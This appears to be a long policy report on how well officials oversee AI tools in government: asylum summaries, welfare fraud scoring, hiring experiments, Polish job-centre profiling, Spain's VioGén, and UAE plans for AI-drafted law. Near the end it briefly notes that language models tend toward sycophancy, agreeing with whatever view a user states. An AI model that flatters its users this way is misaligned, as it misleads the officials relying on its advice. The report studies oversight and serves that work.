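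The claimant would spot a missing fact fastest, but Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found that the Home Office does not tell claimants when it uses AI on their cases. Claimants can correct the record of the interview, but they cannot see the summary. Open Rights Group also warns in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that summaries are more likely to go wrong when the claimant's first language is not English.

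Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays the Home Office's reply that trained caseworkers make the decisions and cannot use the tools in isolation. The reply does not cover what a caseworker knew about the summary when she decided. If she knew that specialists had failed about a fifth of a sample, she would have a good reason to go back to the transcript. If she knew only that colleagues had reported few problems, she would have much weaker evidence than she might think, because the inbox for reporting errors received seven messages in four months.

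Working conditions also affect whether a caseworker has time to check a summary. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports on the Home Office's asylum units in the second half of 2025, just before the summary tool's rollout. The Chief Inspector found that the units had missed their quality targets for over two years. He attributed the decline partly to managers who stressed output over quality, and to rushed recruitment and shortened training. Inexperienced caseworkers with daily targets gain the most from a summary but are the least likely to notice what it omits.

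It isn't clear that the minutes saved have led to faster decisions. Open Rights Group calculated that the Home Office made about 42 per cent fewer initial decisions a month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, while the average time from interview to decision rose by 29 per cent. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases can all affect these figures, so they don't show that the tool slowed decisions. But given these figures, multiplying 23 minutes by the caseload isn't a reliable way to estimate the total time saved.

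### Searching for country information

The policy search tool is better designed in that its answers come with references, and the Home Office says a caseworker needs to open the full country note before deciding. Users in the pilot found the information and references sufficient for 82 per cent of their queries. Of the 37 minutes saved, about 12 came before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. New staff also need this kind of help because they don't yet know which note covers what.

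The AI summarises country notes that are themselves the Home Office's digests of outside reports, so the caseworker reads a summary of a summary. A doubt that a human rights organisation expressed in its report may already be missing from the note. To find it, the caseworker would have to follow the note back to the original report, which takes longer than opening the note.

Quality control of this tool has weakened. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it. The Electronic Immigration Network reported that by August his successor had confirmed the testing had ended.

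A recent appeal shows how weak the basis for a signed decision can be. The Home Office had refused a Moroccan case on the ground that a country note of July 2021 showed sufficient protection for women in the applicant's position. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use* reports that the Upper Tribunal judge could not find the note, and the Home Office's own country team could not confirm that it had ever existed. The judge thought the refusal letter read like AI-generated text, but that suspicion does not establish which tool, if any, produced the letter. Whoever approved the refusal could, with very little effort, have tried to open the one document it depended on.

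### The same kind of score, to help or to accuse

The asylum tools give a caseworker text to read. Many American welfare agencies instead give staff a score or a flag, and the consequences depend heavily on what the agency does with it. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compared thirty government AI systems and sorted them by their main use. Control-oriented systems detect violations, monitor people, or restrict their access to benefits. Support-oriented systems widen access, prevent harm, or reduce paperwork, without directly penalizing the people concerned. Most federal systems were control-oriented, most city systems were support-oriented, and state systems often mixed the two, particularly in welfare.

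A follow-up study, *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026), traces six state and county systems over time. Its main measure is who bears the consequences when a system wrongly flags somebody. Los Angeles County, for example, uses its agencies' records to predict who may soon lose their homes, so that it can offer them help. If a prediction is wrong, the county pays for help that somebody didn't need.

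Michigan's MiDAS system looked for fraud in unemployment claims and harmed the people it wrongly flagged. It attributed fraud to roughly 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015. This began with one administrative decision, but undoing it took nine years of lawsuits and new legislation, ending with a $20 million settlement in 2024. MiDAS also did more than prepare decisions. It issued fraud findings automatically, so there was no official whose reasons for those findings anyone could examine.

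Defaults can also change who bears the consequences of an error. HealthChoice Illinois covers about 80 per cent of the state's recipients of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. An algorithm picks a health plan for anyone who doesn't choose one. The state takes silence as consent, and the plan is fixed after ninety days. A recipient who never opened the letter is then treated as having accepted a plan that perhaps no official looked at.

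Dedyaev argues that welfare systems easily shift from support to control and rarely back, because agencies can count the money they save and the violations they find but can't easily show in a budget that a family avoided homelessness. New York's labour department publicly claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in fraud but could not document the figure when the state's auditor asked for evidence.

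His evidence for a general one-way drift is weaker. He chose the six systems to illustrate parts of the mechanism and coded them by himself, and he could observe the full cost of a reversal only in MiDAS. Washington State, which predicts homelessness among young people leaving foster care, strengthened the supportive side of its system through two ordinary laws in 2018 and 2022.

Washington's designers also wrote down which kind of error they were willing to tolerate. This takes little effort and helps officials by telling them in which direction the score tends to be wrong. In Los Angeles, despite good intentions, one kind of error can go unnoticed. Dedyaev notes that the county's system makes no adverse decisions, so there is nothing to appeal. But a family that the model ranks too low gets no offer and never learns that it might have had one. To find such families, someone at the county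 would have to look among the low scores.

Whether an official has an adequate basis for signing therefore depends on the consequences of the decision. A flag that is wrong three times out of four may be enough to justify a phone call offering help with the rent, but not to justify signing a fraud finding without opening the file.

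## How well officials check AI recommendations

An official who reviews a case file may still miss an error in the AI's recommendation or replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one. Researchers have mainly studied three ways review goes wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Selective adherence* is the tendency to follow the output only when it fits what the person already believed. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject good outputs.

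Suppose the flood-relief system wrongly recommends refusing a family. An official shows automation bias if she signs the refusal even though the surveyor's report in front of her records a metre of water. She shows selective adherence if she signs because she has always thought that people on that estate exaggerate, and would have checked the same recommendation for another street. A colleague shows algorithm aversion if he rejects a correct recommendation because he never trusts the software. One remedy won't suit all three, since training on the dangers of trusting software might reduce automation bias but worsen algorithm aversion.

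### Predictions about teachers

The best-known tests in public administration are three Dutch experiments reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023). Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants from the general public, and the third had 1,345 civil servants.

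In all three studies, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no automation bias. But this comparison doesn't measure how often participants wrongly followed advice. The result would have been the same if they had wrongly followed both sources half the time.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. When a low prediction concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, 12.3 per cent of participants followed it, compared with 8.6 per cent for other teachers. This selective adherence was about as strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's. The gap is small, about 17 people if half of the 904 participants saw each version.

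The civil servants did not show this pattern, and the difference between the two groups of teachers was in the opposite direction. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants differ from the public in other ways, and a single experiment after the scandal can't separate the explanations. If the scandal was the cause, the effect may fade as people forget it.

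These experiments probably tested review under favourable conditions, because the experimenters gave participants the contradicting evidence, whereas a caseworker with a 50-page transcript has to find it. In a policy brief on human oversight, Walter (2023) cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants failed to spot and improve incorrect advice. He concludes that people should monitor AI only where their monitoring has been shown to prevent harm.

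### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment to find out whether human overseers prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. It had three steps:

1. In Italy and Germany, 528 members of the public added up as many sums as they could in five minutes. They also played a game in which they received money, saw it triple, and chose how much to return to the lender.
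2. The researchers trained AI models on the results. A "generic" version used gender and nationality to predict performance, and a "fair" version left them out.
3. They then asked 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking to hire or lend, choosing between two applicants twelve times. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one.

The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well, and they knew which kind of AI they had. The third group followed the generic AI as much as the second group followed the fair one, even though the researchers had told the third group that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

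Neither group followed its AI much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but those with an AI earned no more than those without one.

The advice nevertheless changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, although the bias towards German applicants did not shrink. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, the professionals favoured men too. That group made 5,724 choices, so a small influence in the same direction on each one was enough to reverse the overall pattern.

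The override rate can therefore mislead anyone who uses it to judge control. A manager who saw a professional reject nearly half of the AI's recommendations would probably conclude that the AI had little influence on her. The manager could detect the influence only by comparing groups that had different systems, much as in the swap test for flood files.

EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone doesn't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment clearly supports the claim that oversight isn't enough. As for whether oversight perpetuates discrimination, people ignored the biased AI so often that they probably reduced the effect of its bias, along with the benefit of its accuracy. But they also brought in their own preferences, as German and Italian professionals each favoured people of their own nationality.

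It is uncertain how far this applies to a ministry. The participants were experienced, but adding up sums is very different from doing a job, and nobody's career depended on the outcome. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. An official may be just as unwilling to challenge a system her own ministry bought.

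### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The pooled measure, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

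| People with AI, compared with | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, for choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
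| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People therefore did better with AI's help, but often worse than the AI alone. Which comparison matters depends on a ministry's alternatives. If the law requires an official to decide, the ministry can't use AI alone, so the first row is the relevant one. A ministry that defends its system by saying an official checks it has to look at the other rows, because it is claiming that the official's check removes errors.

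One experiment in the collection shows the reversal. It used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on both tasks. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI. For every 100 reviews, they therefore changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. People identifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors it made in every 100 answers.

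Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment. If so, review works worst on the tasks where a ministry has the most reason to buy a system, which the formula for the final error rate also implies. Models have improved much since June 2023, so more office tasks probably now belong in the table's third row.

Results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages can't be used to predict how well one ministry's officials will check AI recommendations. Many participants were students or online workers, and researchers chose tasks with a known right answer.

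### Job centres and police stations

Field data cover real officials with real workloads, but they usually show little more than how often officials override the AI. The Polish case shows that this rate can be misleading.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. According to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, the system used 24 data points, such as age, disability and answers to a computer-based interview. It put 2 per cent of people in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. People in the third profile lost access to most programmes and could not appeal, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018). The main safeguard was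 therefore the clerk, who was supposed to treat the system's result as advice and make the final decision.

Clerks rarely changed a profile, but automation bias may not be the reason, because many job centres had a low opinion of the system. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed.

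*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) uses interviews, documents and statistics to explain why clerks who disliked the algorithm seldom overruled it. It points to national policy, management and working conditions. HIIG adds that the rules made a profile hard to change. Clerks also worked around the system without openly correcting it, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted.

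This kind of workaround may not appear in any log. One interview question asked for the main obstacle to returning to work and offered 22 fixed answers. A clerk who thought that someone belonged in the second profile could pick an answer that produced it. The computer would then record that she had accepted its recommendation, although she had in effect made the decision herself. Polish override figures therefore don't distinguish clerks who agreed with the recommendation from those who gave up or those who chose answers to get the profile they wanted. Only the last group had much control, and they got it by making the record false. Anyone who later used that record to check whether the scoring worked would be studying answers that clerks had chosen to get around it.

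*How context matters* (2025), which also draws on the Polish case, argues that earlier research concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the setting. It names four groups of factors that shape oversight: policy, organisation, professional norms and technology. This explanation fits the Polish evidence better than automation bias does. A clerk who has to justify every change to a profile, but never has to justify keeping it, has a reason to leave it alone even without a cognitive bias.

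Police in Spain have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a partner will suffer it again. Officers answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man used a weapon, and the resulting score guides how much protection she gets. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* cites a 2014 study in which officers accepted the score 95 per cent of the time. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports the same figure from officials. Officers are trained to overrule the score when the evidence calls for it.

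The 95 per cent figure alone doesn't show whether the score is good or the officers are passive. Officers may also leave a score alone because that is easier than changing it. A woman at "extreme" risk gets round-the-clock police protection, so raising a score can commit colleagues to a lot of work. If an officer lowers a score and the woman dies, people will ask why he did it.

Data on later harm are better evidence about the score than about how well officers checked it. According to The Star, about 8 per cent of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk reported further harm, as did 14 per cent of those rated at low risk. The score thus ranked the two groups correctly, but neither rating meant that a woman was safe. A judicial review of 98 killings found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women as negligible or low risk. The score can still be useful despite this. Eticas' external audit,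 *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, found that the great majority of women who went to the police were rated below medium, so most deaths could fall in the low categories even if each woman in them faced a much smaller risk than women rated higher.

None of these figures shows how many wrong scores the officers could have caught. Finding out would require a blind reassessment of a random sample, as with the flood files, and following up what happened to the women. The women could supply some of the missing facts, but only 35 per cent of those Eticas interviewed had learned their score. Spain overhauled the system in January 2025 (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025), so the acceptance rate is for an older version.

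Officials' own accounts are more reassuring. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline public officials about their use of algorithmic tools. Most often they combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. But an official who defers without noticing will sincerely say she used her own judgement. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the AI's influence was visible only in the aggregate results.

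### What improves checking

The most popular remedies, explaining the recommendation and showing how confident the system is, have the weakest support. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither significantly affected how well people and AI performed together, and they suggest that researchers give these features less attention. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment saw a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics, but still did no better than those without AI.

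Warnings are easy to give, and European law tends to favour them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses the legal consequences of the EU's decision to name automation bias in the act. Yet in an experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, people who were warned that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate relied on it as much as others relied on the fair AI. No group used the generic AI without a warning, so the warning may have had some effect, but it was not enough to stop the discrimination.

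Giving officials independent evidence looks more promising. In the second Dutch experiment, around nine in ten participants did not follow a prediction that the other evidence contradicted. The experiment had no condition without that evidence, so the result supports putting the surveyor's measurement next to the recommendation but doesn't prove that doing so works.

Another option is for the official to decide before she sees the system's output. Suppose the flood system is wrong on 5 per cent of 10,000 files, an official working alone is wrong on 10 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. If each decision is yes or no, they will disagree on 1,400 files and both be wrong on 50. If a senior colleague settles the disagreements and gets 90 per cent of them right, she will make 140 errors, bringing the total to 190. The system alone would have made 500 errors and the official alone 1,000.

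The benefit of having an official judge each case before she sees the AI's recommendation depends on her errors being unrelated to the software's. If a surveyor wrote down the wrong address, both will probably go wrong. Medical research suggests that human and AI errors can differ enough for the method to help. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic case descriptions. Combined groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the people and the models made systematically different errors that cancelled out. An official who sees the recommendation first may start to make the software's errors as well as her own, which would reduce that difference. The evidence for having her judge first is therefore indirect but fairly good. However, the method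 takes a lot of time, because she has to read every file, and the ministry probably bought the software to avoid that.

Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, reviewed 113 papers on language models in decision-making and identified 17 patterns in how people and models share the work. When they tried out the patterns on real diagnostic cases, the role they gave the model could change its answer. Two offices using the same model on the same file might therefore get different recommendations because one asks for a decision and the other asks for comments on an official's draft. They also mention sycophancy, the tendency of these models to agree with their users. An official who judges a case first should therefore not tell the model her view, or it may simply agree with her.

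More time should help officials check recommendations when the evidence takes time to find. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's work supports this only in a general way, by including working conditions among the reasons for the clerks' behaviour. A ministry can't use it to estimate how many errors an extra five minutes per file would catch.

The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed also asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers are a small group, but the request for feedback makes sense, because a caseworker who never hears which of her refusals a tribunal overturned has no way to learn which kinds of recommendation she should distrust.

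### Where reviewers add value

Review is most likely to help when the official has information that the software doesn't. For example, she may have phoned the applicant, or know that the river gauge broke on the night of the flood. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study thought they were better than the software at judging an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities. The experiment didn't test that belief, and hiring managers may well overrate their ability to judge these things. Still, the belief suggests that asking the official for facts the system could not have had, and recording them when she overrides it, would be more useful than telling her to "check everything".

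A ministry could also divide the work in advance, so that the software measures water depths and the official judges hardship. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected tested anything like this. On average, people and AI together did slightly better than whichever did better alone (*g* = 0.22), but the estimate is so uncertain that the combination could actually do moderately worse.

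Nearly all of this evidence concerns single cases. In about 85 per cent of Vaccaro and colleagues' results, people chose from a fixed set of options, and the experimenters knew which option was right. A minister who reviews an AI-drafted eligibility rule has no known right answer to compare it with. Tasks that involved creating content are a little closer to her situation, but the gains found in those tasks come from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

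There is more theory than data on how officials check AI recommendations about policy. In *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, Van Rooy (2024) imagines a system that proposes a park, a commercial centre or housing for a piece of land. The policymaker may favour the first option she sees, or the one that fits her existing views on planning. Van Rooy recommends showing a diverse range of options and explaining how each serves the city's goals. The experiments on single cases suggest that explanations may do little to reduce these biases. A wider range of options might help more, but if the same system produces them all, its criteria for diversity will limit the range.

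A government could test whether seeing an AI draft first changes how many options officials consider. It could give 40 policy teams the same flood scenario and budget, show half of them an AI-drafted rule at the start and the other half only after they had written their own, and count how many substantially different rules each team seriously considered. The experiment would not require knowing which rule was right.

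## AI systems at the centre of policy design and coordination

In the central role, one AI system links laws, data and results across institutions and does work that ministries, law drafters, statisticians and auditors would otherwise share. Since April 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has announced most parts of such a system, but there is much less evidence of how they work in practice.

### One turn of the loop

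In the flood scheme, three ministries pay for damage to homes, farms and shops. With invented figures, one turn of the loop might run as follows:

1. *Linking.* The system connects the relief act, the payment rules of all three ministries, past court rulings, the flood map and the national insurance register. It finds that a farmhouse counts as a home under one rule and as farm property under another, so its owner could claim twice.
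2. *Proposing.* It drafts a common rule that removes the overlap, and splits a budget of 100 million into 60 for homes, 25 for farms and 15 for shops.
3. *Assessing.* It runs the draft rule on the linked data and forecasts that 6,000 households will be entitled to relief.
4. *Approving.* Each minister signs the part that concerns her ministry.
5. *Following.* The ministries pay, and the system tracks how many people each one has paid and how long it took.
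6. *Amending.* It compares the results with a target, drafts a change to the rule, and goes back to step 3.

This could give a minister more control than before. She could learn within days that the shops ministry had fallen behind, whereas the company director in Aghion and Tirole's example has to wait for the annual report. Without the system, three ministries might pay the same farmer twice and never find out.

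The loop also makes it harder for the agriculture minister to change the amount for farms. If she wants 30 million, the extra 5 million has to come from homes or shops, so she needs her colleagues' agreement as well as her own signature. Each minister has signed only one part of the plan, so nobody is formally responsible for the split unless the whole cabinet adopts it.

The target matters even more. Suppose the ministers judge relief for homes by the share of approved households that are paid within 30 days. Of the 6,000 entitled households, 4,500 send photographs and are paid in about 20 days. The other 1,500 have no photographs and wait 60 days for a surveyor, so the score is 75 per cent. The system correctly identifies the cause of the delay and drafts an amendment that makes photographs compulsory. If the next flood brings the same applications, and 300 of the 1,500 find a photograph,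 the ministry will approve 4,800 households and pay them all on time. Its score will rise to 100 per cent, although it will refuse 1,200 families whose homes flooded.

A reviewer would find no faulty calculation in this example. A minister who asked how many entitled families the amendment would exclude could still stop it, but the target gives her no reason to ask.

Errors in data are harder to find when the system uses the same data to make a forecast and to check it. Suppose the insurance register wrongly lists 800 households as covered for flooding. The system leaves them out of its forecast, then later uses the same register to judge that the decisions to refuse them were correct. The forecast matches the result, so the system appears to work well.

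When amendments come too quickly, the ministers also cannot tell which version of the rule produced a result. If the system drafts an amendment every two weeks and the slowest cases take 60 days, the ministers will have signed four amendments before those cases finish.

In *Risks Without Rights*, Rangone and Megale (2025) sort the uses of AI in making laws and rules by how close they are to the decision. "Core" uses are directly part of decision-making, while "ancillary" uses assist without affecting the legislative or regulatory function. "Quasi-core" uses are borderline because they may only support people or may influence what they decide, depending on the case. In the flood loop, drafting the rule is a core use. Tracking payments looks ancillary until the results are used to argue for an amendment.

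### The first Emirati plans

On 14 April 2025, the UAE Cabinet approved a "regulatory intelligence" system and an office to run it, according to the law firm BSA Law. The Regulatory Intelligence Office is part of the Cabinet's General Secretariat. The system is to connect federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, said it would track the daily impact of laws on people and the economy and regularly suggest updates. It would also follow legislation abroad and look for gaps and inconsistencies in the UAE's own laws.

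That plan covers nearly every step of the flood loop, but for a whole legal system instead of one scheme. BSA Law describes a cycle in which the people overseeing it still make the final decisions.

A few months later, The National (2025) reported that the government would make a National Artificial Intelligence System an advisory member of the Cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council, and the boards of federal bodies and government firms from January 2026. An advisory member has no formal authority over decisions, but it may have a lot of influence. The title doesn't specify when board members will consult the system. If they read its advice before forming a view, the advice could shape the discussion, much as a recommendation at the top of a file does. If they ask for it only at the end, it works more like a second opinion.

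The UAE government published a white paper at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Its main idea is a "digital twin", a live digital copy of the country's whole regulatory system. According to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), the twin monitors changes, simulates effects on the economy and society, and proposes amendments to laws. It also connects to enforcement and to how courts apply the law.

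Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* describes how people would use AI to make law in the UAE. A policymaker could ask the AI how a proposed law would interact with existing ones. The AI would draft legislation within parameters that people set, submit it for review, and then measure the effects of a new law against defined metrics. Depending on the results, the government might issue guidance or make local adjustments to the law. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at the firm, expects the rules for businesses to change more often.

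The white paper ranks clear, coherent legislation above faster lawmaking. Under its framework for human control, Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop, AI assists legislators and people make the decisions at every critical point. Much then depends on who decides which points are critical. In the flood loop, signing the rule is obviously a critical point. The choice of a 30-day target may look like a technical setting, but it led to the refusal of 1,200 families.

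The Cabinet's secretariat wrote the white paper with two private companies, the accounting and consulting firm PwC and Presight, an AI company that belongs to the Emirati group G42. PwC's senior partner for the Middle East said the firm was helping to design the regulatory system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition implies that if a contractor's engineers know a system's limits best, the ministers who sign the system's proposals need some way to learn about those limits.

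In the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), the Cabinet's secretary-general gave the official position on responsibility: "AI may inform decision-making, but responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human." She also said the government was still developing the regulatory system, nine months after the Cabinet approved it.

### Half of the government in two years

In April 2026 the UAE announced a far larger plan, to move half of federal government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI carries out a series of steps by itself to reach a goal. The language was bolder than in January. In Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the prime minister describes the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and calls AI the government's "executive partner". He expects it to evaluate results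 and make improvements in real time.

This is hard to reconcile with a framework in which people decide at every critical point. The two could be compatible if AI acted alone in routine services while people kept decisions on laws and policy. But introducing improvements in real time could mean changing a waiting time on a website or changing who gets a benefit.

The plan also gives ministers and directors general a strong reason to adopt AI, because the government will assess them over the two years on how well and how fast they make the change. If a director general stops a system for a month because it is refusing too many families, she is using her control as she should, but she will score lower on speed than a colleague who never checked. The government says the rollout will depend on continuous assessment of performance and impact, which might protect her if that assessment counts wrongful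 refusals.

Under the framework that followed, each ministry or federal body has a team led by its minister or head. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* explains that the team carries out the transformation and sets the targets and indicators for evaluating it. The people whom the government judges on adopting AI therefore also help choose how to measure its success. The Cabinet approved a first package of services for citizens, residents and businesses, and a programme to train 80,000 employees.

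Middle East AI News, a newsletter that uses AI in its writing and editing, reports that the government unveiled four working agents in May. In June it started 90-day sprints in which 50 federal entities were to build their own. The early work focused on transactions such as tax auditing and procurement. More than 100 officials later met at a workshop in Dubai to launch a "strategic track" that brings AI into policy formulation under the slogan "human leads, AI enables".

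A tax-auditing agent can have serious consequences for a taxpayer, but it doesn't write the tax law. Its work belongs to the preparatory role, or to plain automation if it acts without a person's decision. The programme moves towards the central role in its strategic track.

### The Cabinet AI Advisor

On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet launched its own system, the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes 32 specialised AI advisers that analyse the policies, legislation and programmes that come before the Cabinet. They compare each one with practice abroad and national priorities, estimate its financial, economic, social and environmental impact, and make recommendations. The prime minister said the system would also work with ministers around the clock to follow up decisions and their implementation.

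Of the Emirati announcements, the Advisor best fits a central role in policy design and coordination. It appraises proposals from across the government and tracks what happens to them after approval. A minister could use it to test a plan that her department favoured too strongly. It could also identify social harms that a finance ministry had overlooked.

The 32 advisers may not give independent opinions, however, because they draw their recommendations from the same approved set of inputs and sources. If the insurance register in the flood example were on that list, the financial adviser and the social adviser would work from the same 800 wrong entries, and their agreement would add little evidence that they were right. Whoever approves the list has a good deal of control over the decision environment, meaning the information, categories, options, defaults and deadlines that ministers face.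 But the restriction should also keep out unreliable material and make it easier to reconstruct why the system recommended something.

At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved an AI-supported system for issuing Cabinet decisions, to keep work going and make decisions faster. "Supported" could mean that the software formats decisions ministers have already made and sends them to the right departments. It could also mean that the software drafts decisions, collects approvals between meetings and treats silence after a deadline as consent. Ministers would have much less control in the second case, though every decision would still go out in the Cabinet's name. The announcement says the system operates "within a governed framework" but does not explain what the framework requires of ministers.

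### A common platform

On 25 November 2026 the UAE Cabinet endorsed FedAI, a shared national infrastructure on which federal bodies can build and run AI assistants (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026). It also approved Mira, described as a concierge agent in Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), which is to help the public use government services from March 2027. Two days later, The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reported on the growing number of organisations involved.

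FedAI matters for the central role because it could connect institutions, though it does not draft policy. With a common platform, the government can apply one security standard and keep one kind of log, which should help anyone who later investigates a decision. But if three ministries build their flood systems on the same platform and the same model, they may all make the same mistake, and comparing their results would not reveal it. The government would also find it harder to withdraw a platform that runs half its services than to switch off one ministry's sorting tool.

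### Announcements and documented use

A forecast about the regulatory intelligence system was later reported as a result. In April 2025 the government forecast that the system would speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent, counting research, drafting, evaluation and enactment together. In its 2026 coverage of the Cabinet AI Advisor, Middle East AI News wrote that trials in early 2025 had sped up legislative drafting by up to 70 per cent. The secretary-general was still describing the system as under development in January 2026, so the 70 per cent is best treated as a target.

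Evidence for the rest of the programme is uneven. The government's own announcements document the approvals well, and there are reports of working agents for transactions. For the regulatory system and the Cabinet AI Advisor, the announcements describe functions but don't name a law that AI drafted or a proposal that ministers rejected after reading its advice. They also don't give an override rate, though one would be hard to interpret. A few worked examples would help a lot. If the Cabinet published one AI assessment with the ministers' decision and their reasons for departing from the advice, outsiders could begin to judge who had shaped the decision.

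Cabinets keep their internal papers confidential, so a lack of public examples is weak evidence of whether ministers simply follow the system or control it.

### The decree-law of December 2026

On 8 December 2026 newspapers reported a UAE decree-law on how federal bodies may use AI. According to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026), the law requires human review of decisions, recommendations and procedures generated by AI, and bars AI systems from taking over the roles or decision-making powers of government authorities.

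Al Amir (2026), in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, explains that the law also lets federal bodies use AI to carry out their functions and make decisions without each separate law having to be amended. The competent authority remains responsible, and using AI does not count as transferring or delegating its powers. The Carltona principle has a similar effect for human officials in English law, but ministers can question or move those officials, and the decree-law's rule on delegation doesn't give the competent authority the same control over software.

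The law gives discretion special protection. The authority may use AI for analysis and to prepare recommendations, but AI may not replace it in exercising discretion. In the flood scheme, a system could therefore recommend that relief go only to uninsured households, as long as the minister made the choice. How much this legal separation between recommending and deciding matters in practice depends on how the minister handles the recommendation.

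The most detailed account of the UAE's decree-law on AI in federal bodies is Al Bayan's Arabic article *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026). The decree-law requires human review, but the review must be proportionate to the use, the risk and the system's autonomy, and it can take different forms under regulations that the Cabinet will issue. Automated decisions are allowed unless an existing law expressly forbids them. "Human review" could therefore mean that an official reads every refusal before it goes out, or that she checks a sample a month later.

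Al Bayan also reports that the decree-law exempts uses in which AI only generates content, analyses information or offers suggestions, and cannot independently determine a course of action or carry out procedures with other tools. This is sensible for a program that corrects the grammar in a letter. On its face, however, the exemption might also cover a system that only drafts the eligibility rule for three ministries, because the ministers would carry out every step. The exemption depends on how much the software can do by itself, but a system that can only write can still have a large influence on policy.

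It is unclear whether the Cabinet AI Advisor is exempt. Analysing policies and recommending changes appears to be an exempt use, but following up on decisions with ministers and supporting the system that issues them may involve enough independent action to bring it under the law.

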